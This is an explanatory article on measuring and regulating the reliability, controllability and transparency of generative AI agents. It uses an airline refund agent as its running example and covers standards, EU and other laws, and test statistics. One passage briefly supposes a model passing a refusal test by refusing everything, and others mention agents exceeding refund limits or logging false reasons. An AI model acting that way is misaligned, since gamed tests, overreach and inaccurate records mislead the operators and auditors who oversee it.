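# Reliability and controllability of generative AI systems when nobody is attacking them

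## What reliable, controllable and transparent mean, and how they differ from secure

Generative models are computer programs that produce new content, such as text, code or images, in response to an input. Companies first offered them to the public mostly as chatbots and image makers, and a person looked at each result before using it. Many now answer customers, edit software and move money through other programs without that check. These systems sometimes fail in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make them fail. It then matters how often they fail, whether their operators can steer and stop them, and whether anyone can find out afterwards what happened. Whether an intruder could break them is a separate question, and engineers have long used separate terms for it.

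### From a model to an agent

A language model, the kind of generative model that produces text, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

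$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Engineers call drawing tokens this way "sampling". An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 draws, and one unlikely draw early on (a "no" where "yes" was more probable) changes the odds for everything after it. Two customers who type the same question can therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the more probable tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change which token it picks when two are almost equally probable.

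An agent is a generative model set up to take a series of actions through tools, with no person approving each step. The model only produces text, but some of that text follows an agreed format, such as the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The software around the model reads this text, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model produces a closing message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this software an agent harness or scaffold. Developers use both words loosely, which prompted Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). In the broad sense, the harness includes the standing instructions, tools, permissions, spending limits and logs. All of these affect reliability, since even an agent with a good model will be unreliable if, for example, its refund tool is badly written.

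An airline might put an agent of this kind in its customer chat. The model receives the fare rules, a page of instructions and the passenger's messages. It has tools to look up and change bookings, search for flights, issue refunds and hand the conversation to staff. Most refunds go out without human review. Anthropic's engineers use nearly the same example to distinguish an agent's closing message from the outcome. The message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

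### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the standard vocabulary for describing what goes wrong in computer systems comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. Their *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

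Suppose someone at the airline loads last year's fare rules by mistake. The outdated rules are a fault, which lies dormant until a passenger asks about a fare whose rule has changed. The text the model is working from then contains a wrong refund amount, which is the error. When the refund tool runs and the airline pays the wrong sum, the system has failed. If the passenger closes the chat before that happens, the error never becomes a failure.

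Avižienis and colleagues also separate solid faults, which an engineer can reproduce at will, from elusive ones, which appear only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Sampling also makes faults elusive, because the same passenger, booking and words may trigger a fault on one run and not on the next.

They define failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification, because the specification may itself be wrong. They grant that failures can then be "subjective and disputable", since somebody has to judge them. The judgement is trivial for a program that adds up invoices, but not for a paragraph telling a bereaved passenger which documents to send. Software testers use the term "oracle" for the procedure that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and every failure rate for a generative model depends on one.

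### Three properties that come apart

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its operator requires, under stated conditions of use, for a stated time or number of requests. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a near-identical definition from an international vocabulary, but defines an ability where this one defines a probability. To get a number, let $Q(x)$ be the operational profile, meaning the probability distribution over the requests that the system receives in actual use, and let $f(x)$ be the chance that it fails on request $x$. The probability of failure on demand, and the reliability over $n$ independent requests, are then

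$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\, f(x), \qquad R(n) = (1-p)^n$$

An agent with $p = 0.001$ has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a failure.

Because the formula includes $Q$, the figure depends on both the system and how it is used. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) points out that, strictly, a system has no single reliability. Suppose the airline's agent fails on 0.1% of seat changes and on 5% of refunds for trips with several legs. In a quiet week, when 95% of requests are seat changes and 5% are these refunds, it fails on roughly 0.35% of requests. In the week after a snowstorm, when the two are equally common, the same unchanged agent fails on about 2.6%.

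Controllability is the degree to which an operator or user can get the output or behaviour they want, keep it within limits, and stop it. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (2022), defines it more narrowly, as the ability of a human or another external agent to intervene in a system's functioning. This definition covers a stop button but less clearly covers getting the wanted behaviour in the first place. Control theorists make that part precise by asking which outputs the allowed inputs can produce.

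Transparency is the degree to which people can learn what a system did, why, and how sure it was. The word has other uses. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) uses it for understanding a model's inner workings and for explaining its final decisions, and notes that others use it for openness about how a company developed the model.

The boundaries between these properties are partly convention. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve metrics in total. It includes whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results under predictability. That fits better under transparency, because two agents can fail equally often even if only one gives warning.

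The airline can suffer each kind of failure without the others. The agent is unreliable if it handles a request correctly nine times out of ten, but the tenth time cancels a passenger's Tuesday seat without booking the Thursday one they asked for. Control fails when the agent pays a €480 refund that the passenger is owed, although the airline has told it to pass anything above €300 to staff. This would also count as unreliable if the limit were written into the requirements, but controllability concerns whether the agent's behaviour changes when the airline changes the limit. Transparency fails when the agent pays the correct refund, within its limit, but records as the reason a schedule change that never happened, which misleads an auditor reading the record.

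A system can also have any one of these properties without the other two. An agent that gets 9,999 requests in 10,000 right is reliable, even if it keeps no records and runs every conversation to its end whatever the staff do. An agent with a working stop switch and instructions that take effect at once is controllable, even if it gets one fare in ten wrong and leaves no record of why. An agent that ignores the refund limit is still transparent if it logs every action and the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, because the airline can see how badly it performs. Buying a stronger model does not necessarily make an agent more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues stress that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one highly reliable within its range.

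### What an attacker changes

Security is resistance to people who deliberately try to misuse a system or make it fail. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way criteria, such as whether a fault is in hardware or software and whether it comes from inside or outside the system. Another criterion is whether the fault is malicious. In their scheme, an attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside.

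*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) also divides the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. Reliability differs slightly from safety in this sense because it includes failures that hurt nobody, but the same reasoning applies. The paper illustrates it with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check for errors caused by noise. The checksum is useless against a person who alters the message on purpose, since that person can recompute it too. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

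Intent changes where the inputs come from, and so how failure should be measured. Passengers' ordinary requests come from a distribution, so the airline can sample them, count failures and expect next month to look similar. An attacker picks the input, so the relevant quantity becomes the worst case, $\max_x f(x)$, instead of the average, $\sum_x Q(x) f(x)$. The average can be tiny even when the worst case is 1. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure route that chance triggers one time in a million but that an attacker who controls the route can exploit every time. If some odd wording makes the airline's agent refund a non-refundable ticket, and one passenger in a million uses it by chance, the loss is negligible. If somebody posts the wording on a travel forum, other passengers can use it deliberately, and the loss is no longer negligible.

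Attackers also learn, dropping attacks that have failed and inventing ones that nobody had listed. Littlewood and colleagues therefore concluded that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability figures depend on. They thought security might still be measurable, and tentatively proposed replacing time with effort, which might combine money, skill and hours. Security would then be described by the probability $R(e) = P(E > e)$ that the effort $E$ needed for the next breach exceeds $e$. They called the contrast between an inventive attacker and a perverse nature "rather subtle", because the system's owner sees unforeseen inputs either way.

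Eleven years later, Avižienis and colleagues gave two examples of evaluations that still lacked a widely accepted basis in probability: security against intentional faults and safety against accidental development faults. So a failure rate is meaningful when there is no attacker, but people may not be able to measure it as precisely as they need.

If we separate reliability from security by the source of the inputs, some apparent security problems fall under reliability. For example, if the agent mistakenly shows one passenger another's itinerary, it breaches confidentiality even though nobody attacked it. Littlewood and colleagues argued that reliability methods can handle such accidental breaches.

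### Whether the line holds

In practice, reliability and security are less separate than the two formulas suggest. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study, yet they mark an agent down if it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". An agent that behaves differently after such harmless rewording plausibly gives an attacker more weaknesses to exploit. Lin and colleagues note more generally that non-malicious flaws, such as poor checking of inputs, make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that the model reads. This fits the 2004 taxonomy, in which an external fault usually does harm only where the system already has an internal vulnerability, typically somebody's innocent mistake.

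Some users also fall between attackers and ordinary users. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. A passenger who rephrases a refund request four times until the agent agrees is also hard to classify, though persistent customers surely belong in the operational profile. A single event can also involve both a security failure and a safety failure. In Lin and colleagues' example, someone hijacks a self-driving car, which is a security breach, and the car crashes, which is a safety failure.

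All this supports managing safety and security together. Qi and colleagues argue that risk management must cover both explicitly, because conflating them can lead to neglect of one. Medical device makers in the United States already had to follow a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 the regulator found it necessary to issue guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity too. Qi's group also searched a 2023 technical report on a large language model by Touvron and colleagues and counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none about attacks on AI. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* likewise recommends a unified framework, on the ground that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in the other.

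Resistance to accidents and resistance to attack need separate evidence even when they are managed together, because one can improve without the other. Qi and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which a defence that attackers had already defeated still gave substantial protection against common, accidental distortions. They also cite the opposite case, in which training a model on hostile examples can improve its worst-case behaviour while lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The standards of proof differ too. A single successful attack largely discredits a security defence, whereas a measure that prevents most accidents is worth having even though it misses some.

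Attacks and malfunctions also call for different incident records. An undated post on the OECD's AI policy site, *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, points out that after an attack, investigators need to know how easily others could repeat it and how widely the method has spread. Those facts determine whether publishing the weakness would help defenders more than attackers. Requiring the same information after an ordinary malfunction could obscure the details that matter.

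The evidence favours the reply, but it doesn't undermine the case for joint management. The airline can have one team and one incident log, but it needs two sets of tests. For reliability, it replays a random sample of past conversations and counts the failures. For security, it pays people to look for wording that breaks the refund rules. One success is enough to show a problem, but a week without one is only weak evidence that a more inventive person would fail the next week. The OECD post recommends a clear route for escalating a safety incident to a security one, which the airline could use when nobody can yet tell which kind of incident an odd refund was.

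## What standards and laws require

Official texts on AI mostly treat accidents and attacks separately, much as the airline needs a separate set of tests for each. They are far vaguer about how often a system may fail. The documents that describe reliability most carefully are voluntary. The EU rules that make reliability a legal duty do not apply yet, and as they stand they will not cover an agent that only changes bookings and pays refunds.

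### Voluntary frameworks

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "valid and reliable" and, separately, "secure and resilient". NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other characteristics and a necessary condition for trusting a system. It defines accuracy as closeness to the true or accepted value, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including uses nobody planned for. For the airline, accuracy means paying the amount the fare rules specify, and robustness means still doing so in the week after a snowstorm.

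The separation is only partial. NIST puts resilience in the same entry as security, but resilience also covers unexpected events that no attacker caused, such as the booking system going offline for an hour. Control has no entry of its own, and NIST mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system only as one practical approach to safety.

NIST says accuracy figures should come with a realistic test set that represents expected use and with details of the method. An auditor can check for both. But NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment. A company could therefore follow NIST's framework with an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong, as long as somebody has weighed that rate and accepted it.

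NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*. The profile names twelve risks that generative models create or worsen, and it lists confabulation (false content that a model states confidently) separately from information security. It suggests actions against each risk but doesn't set a tolerable rate of confabulation.

ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, puts robustness under reliability, and both transparency and "user controllability" under usability. It puts "intervenability", an operator's ability to step in before harm occurs, under security. A stop button could therefore count towards usability if a user presses it, or security if an operator does. The model is useful as a checklist of what to evaluate, but it sets no pass marks.

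ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) covers control in more detail. Under this technical specification, the system must show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller can be a person or another program, but it must be outside the AI system. Telling the model in advance to stop when it is unsure would therefore not count as control in this sense.

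These conditions are easier to apply to machinery than to conversation. The specification recommends that designers divide a system's operation into discrete states, each of which lasts long enough to test, is visible through logs or similar means, and has a defined way to enter it. A language model works from a growing text rather than from states like these, but the harness can supply them. For example, the airline's engineers could define "looking up", "changing a booking" and "handed to staff" as states, and test every move between them.

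TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it classifies uncertain states as unsafe. It also defines an atomic operation as one that either happens completely or not at all. If staff stop an AI agent after it has cancelled a passenger's Tuesday seat but before it has booked the Thursday one, the agent halts in an unsafe state. Engineers can prevent this by making the two steps a single atomic operation.

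### Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 legally requires similar properties in systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, covers transparency and requires the provider to supply instructions for the deployer. These must state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels. They must also describe known risks, oversight measures, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. An auditor can easily check that the figures are present and can repeat the tests to see whether they hold. But the article is written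 for deployers and offers nothing to a passenger who wants to know why an agent refused a refund. It also doesn't require a system to show how confident it is in a particular answer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't specify how quickly a stop must work.

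Testers can press a stop button a thousand times and count the safe halts. It is much harder to establish whether a tired supervisor would notice one wrong refund among 400 correct ones, and the article includes no measure for that. TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which seems right, since oversight requires both a working button and someone who knows when to press it.

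The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 says the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operations. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities, for example by poisoning training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes.

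The article requires an "appropriate" level of each property and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics, but the article sets no minimum and has the Commission encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. It is therefore easier for an inspector to show that a provider misstated its error rate than to show that the rate was too high.

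*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. It also examines Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, but has no matching duty on accuracy. So if the airline builds its agent on such a model, EU law requires the model's maker to protect it from theft, but not to ensure that it gets fare rules right.

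### Which systems the Act binds, and when

These three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and according to the law firm Cooley (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

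The airline's agent almost certainly falls outside both groups. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. Screening pilots' job applications would probably put an agent in one of these fields, but rebooking passengers probably would not. The product route mostly covers safety components, and the amendment's recitals exclude systems meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient.

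Article 50 does apply to the agent. Its transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. Providers must design chatbots and AI agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, according to the Commission's guidance on the article. They must also mark generated content in a form that machines can detect, though systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement. A tester can check the notice to passengers in a minute, but the notice doesn't affect whether they get the right refund.

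The lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing standards. Under the Act, European standards bodies write detailed technical standards, and the Commission checks them against the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission then cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard gives a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a company following it complies with the duties it covers.

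The first harmonised standard was cited in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es's *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work more than how often its product fails. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 standards still in development at the responsible committee. One of these drafts, EN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Comments on it closed in January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, its entry at ISS, the Serbian standards institute. Another draft covers cybersecurity, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its publication date as January 2027. Until the accuracy standard is final, providers have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means.

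### China and the American states

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, which would plausibly include an airline's chat agent. Providers must take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content, and must keep the service safe, stable and continuous. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The reliability duty is broader than the EU's because it isn't limited to high-risk uses, but it is no more precise.

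China's cybersecurity standards committee set the numbers in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of a sample it should answer. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. Most of the risks in the 2024 document concern unlawful or discriminatory content, but they also include inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which may help explain why a cybersecurity committee sets pass marks for ordinary answers.

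American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, concentrate on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, but ordinary errors, such as ten thousand wrong refunds, would not have to be reported. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state law to do so according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

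### The numbers in functional safety

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants work to explicit failure targets. Their basic standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Each of its four safety integrity levels sets a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year. For one that acts more often or continuously, the range is in dangerous failures per hour.

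| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

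A wrong refund injures nobody, so the airline's agent has no integrity level, but the table can still put its failure rates in perspective. The agent failed on 0.35% of requests in a quiet week and 2.6% after a snowstorm, which would move it from level 2 to level 1 in the column for rare use. That column is too lenient for an agent that works all day. At 1,000 requests an hour, a 0.35% failure rate means 3.5 failures an hour, whereas even level 1 for systems in constant use permits no more than one in 100,000 hours.

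Neither NIST's framework nor Articles 13 to 15 set any comparable number. The Chinese pass marks are the closest, but they are far looser, since up to 10% of the sampled answers may be unacceptable. The questions also come from a prepared bank, so the result is not a probability of failure in actual use.

IEC 61508 relies less on numbers than the table suggests. Electronic parts fail at random, and engineers can estimate the rate from records of similar parts. Software fails because of design mistakes, and for these the standard relies mainly on development and testing techniques, which become stricter at each level. A company can therefore claim level 3 for a safety function without measuring how often its software fails.

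### For and against numerical targets

Inspectors can check whether a system meets a numeric target, but they can disagree indefinitely about whether an error rate is "appropriate". A target also lets a buyer compare products. Perhaps most usefully, it forces people to settle awkward questions early. To state that an agent fails on fewer than one refund in 1,000, the airline has to decide what counts as a failure, who judges it, and which passengers' requests go into the sample. Once Article 13 applies, providers of high-risk systems will have to tell deployers what accuracy to expect, so for them the only dispute is who sets the minimum.

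The Act, however, covers systems as different as exam graders and border checks, and no single failure rate could suit them all. Even for one system, a failure rate means little without a stated operational profile, as the snowstorm shows. NIST notes that some types of failure cause greater harm than others, and an agent could meet an overall target while making its few mistakes on the most expensive tickets. Targets can also be gamed. A model that refused everything would pass the Chinese test on forbidden questions, which is presumably why the same document caps refusals of legitimate ones. Finally, showing that a system meets a very low target takes more testing than most operators can afford.

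These objections are strong against setting one number in a general law. They are much weaker against numbers that an operator sets for a single use, if the operator writes down the profile and the method of judging beforehand. The law could reasonably require the operator to publish these targets and report the results, and let sector regulators or the operator choose the values.

### Six requirements for the airline's agent

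The airline could therefore adopt the general duties voluntarily and add its own figures to them. The figures below are illustrative. For the first two requirements, trained staff work out the correct result from the fare rules without having seen the agent's decision.

1. In a random sample of real requests, at most one in 200 ends with a wrong booking or a wrong refund. The airline counts ordinary and disrupted weeks separately, so the agent described above would pass in the quiet week and fail after the snowstorm.
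2. Testers send the same request to a test copy of the agent eight times, with harmless changes of wording. All eight attempts end in the correct outcome for at least 95 of every 100 requests tested.
3. The agent never pays a refund above the airline's limit without staff approval. When the airline lowers the limit from €300 to €200, the new limit governs every later payment, including those in conversations already under way. A single breach in testing is a fail.
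4. Staff can stop any conversation or take it over. Within ten seconds the agent takes no further action, and every booking is either unchanged or completely changed.
5. From the log alone, an auditor can tell which tools the agent used, what it paid and which fare rule it applied. In a random sample of 200 refunds, the recorded reason matches the booking data in at least 198.
6. The agent attaches a confidence figure to each refund decision before paying. Of the decisions it marks as 90% certain, between 87% and 93% prove correct, in a sample large enough to tell.

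## What theory says about proving that failures are rare

The first of the airline's six requirements allows at most one wrong outcome in 200 requests. Suppose staff check 100 conversations and find no mistakes. This is only limited evidence that the agent meets the requirement, because an agent that fails once in 50 requests would still get through 100 without a mistake about 13% of the time. Software engineers worked out decades ago how many requests a test needs. By the same arithmetic, some failure rates are too low for any practical test to confirm.

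### How large a test has to be

To estimate the probability of failure on demand, a tester draws requests at random from the operational profile, runs each one, and uses an oracle to mark the outcome as correct or failed. The share of failures is the estimate. With a generative model, answers vary as well as requests. Let $O(x,y)$ be 1 if the oracle counts answer $y$ to request $x$ as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The chance of failing on request $x$ is then

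$$f(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, O(x,y)$$

The tester can run each sampled request once instead of computing this sum, because over many requests both the requests and the answers appear in their natural proportions.

Now suppose the test finds no failures at all. For a failure probability $p$ and $n$ independent requests, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, as before. The tester wants a system that is only just unacceptable to have at most a 5% chance of passing, which requires

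$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

After such a test, engineers claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Requests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A good system can easily fail a test this strict. In a quiet week the airline's agent fails on about 0.35% of requests, which meets the requirement of one in 200 (0.5%), but it has only a 12% chance of handling 598 requests without a mistake. The airline can allow some failures if it also lengthens the test. One failure in about 950 requests supports the same claim, as do two in about 1,260. To give this agent an 80% chance of passing, the airline would need to check roughly 12,000 requests, because distinguishing 0.35%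 from 0.5% takes a large sample.

Most of the work is in the oracle, the means of deciding whether each outcome is correct. If a trained employee needs five minutes to work out the correct refund, checking 12,000 requests takes 1,000 hours. An airline with 1,000 requests an hour would receive the three million needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million in four months, but checking them would take about 140 working years. A program that checked outcomes would remove most of this work, but the airline would then have to show that the program is right.

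Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a planned test of this kind for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings call for it. The target was one failure in 1,000 demands, which is modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simpler system without software. Reaching 99% confidence required 4,603 demands without a failure, and the plan called for 5,000. Everyone involved accepted that the utility's simulator produced realistic demands and that they could judge each response correctly. Real demands were also likely to be far apart in time, which made independence plausible. The airline can't assume that any of these conditions hold.

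### One failure in a billion hours

The strictest integrity level in IEC 61508 covers rates as low as one dangerous failure per billion hours of continuous use. The calculation for requests also works for hours. If a system fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, it survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$ takes about $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. For one failure per billion hours, that is about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

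The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument in detail in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that may fail with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and one running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

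They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from a record of repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed successive bugs. The decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extending the line suggests that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

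Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs rarely in real use. If a program gets one input a day and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the test takes only 1.3 years. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. They also don't accept the common proposal of running several separately written versions, because it assumes the versions fail independently, which nobody can test at such low failure rates.

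Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking how long a system will keep working. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate watches a system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

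The chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours is therefore one half. After a year without failures, the odds of another such year are even, and the test provides very little evidence about the next thousand years. A program may well be that reliable, but nobody could establish it by testing alone. An observer could be more confident with strong evidence of another kind, such as a proof that the program is correct.

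A busy agent runs into this problem well before a billion hours. At 1,000 requests an hour, even the level 1 limit for continuous use equals one dangerous failure in 100 million requests. The airline would need 300 million requests without a failure to support a claim that its agent meets that limit. Its actual target of one in 200 is far easier to test. Testing is therefore a practical way to show that a customer-service agent is reliable enough to handle refunds, but it can't show that the agent could safely control a reactor.

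### Why the count starts again after a fix

Suppose the reactor software fails on the 1,000th demand of its test. The engineers have to repair it because regulators won't license a safety system with a known fault, even though one failure in 6,636 demands would also give 99% confidence in the target. Since the earlier successes came from the old version, the usual response is to count from zero and require another 4,603 demands without a failure from the repaired version.

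Littlewood and Wright show that starting the test again after a repair can be too lenient because it ignores the earlier failure, even though it also gives no credit for earlier successes. If the repairs achieved nothing, a system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of passing each 2,995-request test. After 14 attempts, it would more likely than not have passed at least once.

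Their alternative treats an early failure as evidence of poor quality. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and update it with everything seen so far. This changes the length of the first test by only one demand, to 4,602, but makes the length of the next depend on when the failure came:

- After a failure on the first demand, the repaired system must handle 6,634 more without a failure.
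- After one on the 1,000th, it must handle 5,635.
- After one on the 4,602nd, the last of the test, 2,033 are enough.

The two approaches agree only if the failure comes on demand 2,033.

This rule assumes that the repair does no harm, but Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a repair may introduce a new fault. The assumption is probably weaker for an agent than for conventional software. If the airline adds a sentence about bereavement fares to the agent's instructions, every later answer depends on the new text, including answers about seat changes. The safest policy is to disregard earlier successes but still count earlier failures as a warning. The same applies when a supplier updates the model, even if the airline has changed nothing.

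### What changes for language models

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the old definitions still work but each step of the calculation becomes harder. Benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, don't remove the difficulty, because many consist of deliberately hard questions. Such questions are useful for finding faults but don't show how often users will encounter them.

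Zhao illustrates the difference with Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. A tester who looks for unusual failures may therefore find many faults without making the product noticeably more reliable.

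The operational profile also differs between users. A business traveller who mostly changes seats and a family with a three-leg trip can see quite different failure rates from the same agent. They may disagree about what counts as a failure, for example when the agent hands a simple request to staff instead of settling it. An average over all passengers can hide a group that the agent serves badly.

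Small changes of wording matter too. A profile might record how often passengers ask for a refund on a cancelled flight, but they phrase the request in many ways. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That doesn't translate directly into a failure rate, because few real users may write in the worst format. The tester needs to know how often each form occurs, which a sample of real conversations captures automatically, unlike a list of test questions written by staff.

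Oracles for language models make mistakes, whether they are people or other models. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$, the oracle misses a fraction $m$ of failures, and it wrongly marks a fraction $a$ of good answers as failures. The tester then observes a rate of

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-m) + (1-p)a$$

If $p = 0.001$, $m = 0.2$ and $a = 0.005$, the tester sees a failure rate of about 0.58%, nearly six times the true one. Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms because they make an agent look better than it is. If an oracle misses a fifth of failures and never raises a false alarm, the 2,995-request test would need about 3,750 requests. Testers can estimate these error rates by having experts recheck a sample. Agreement between two model judges is less useful because they may share a bias.

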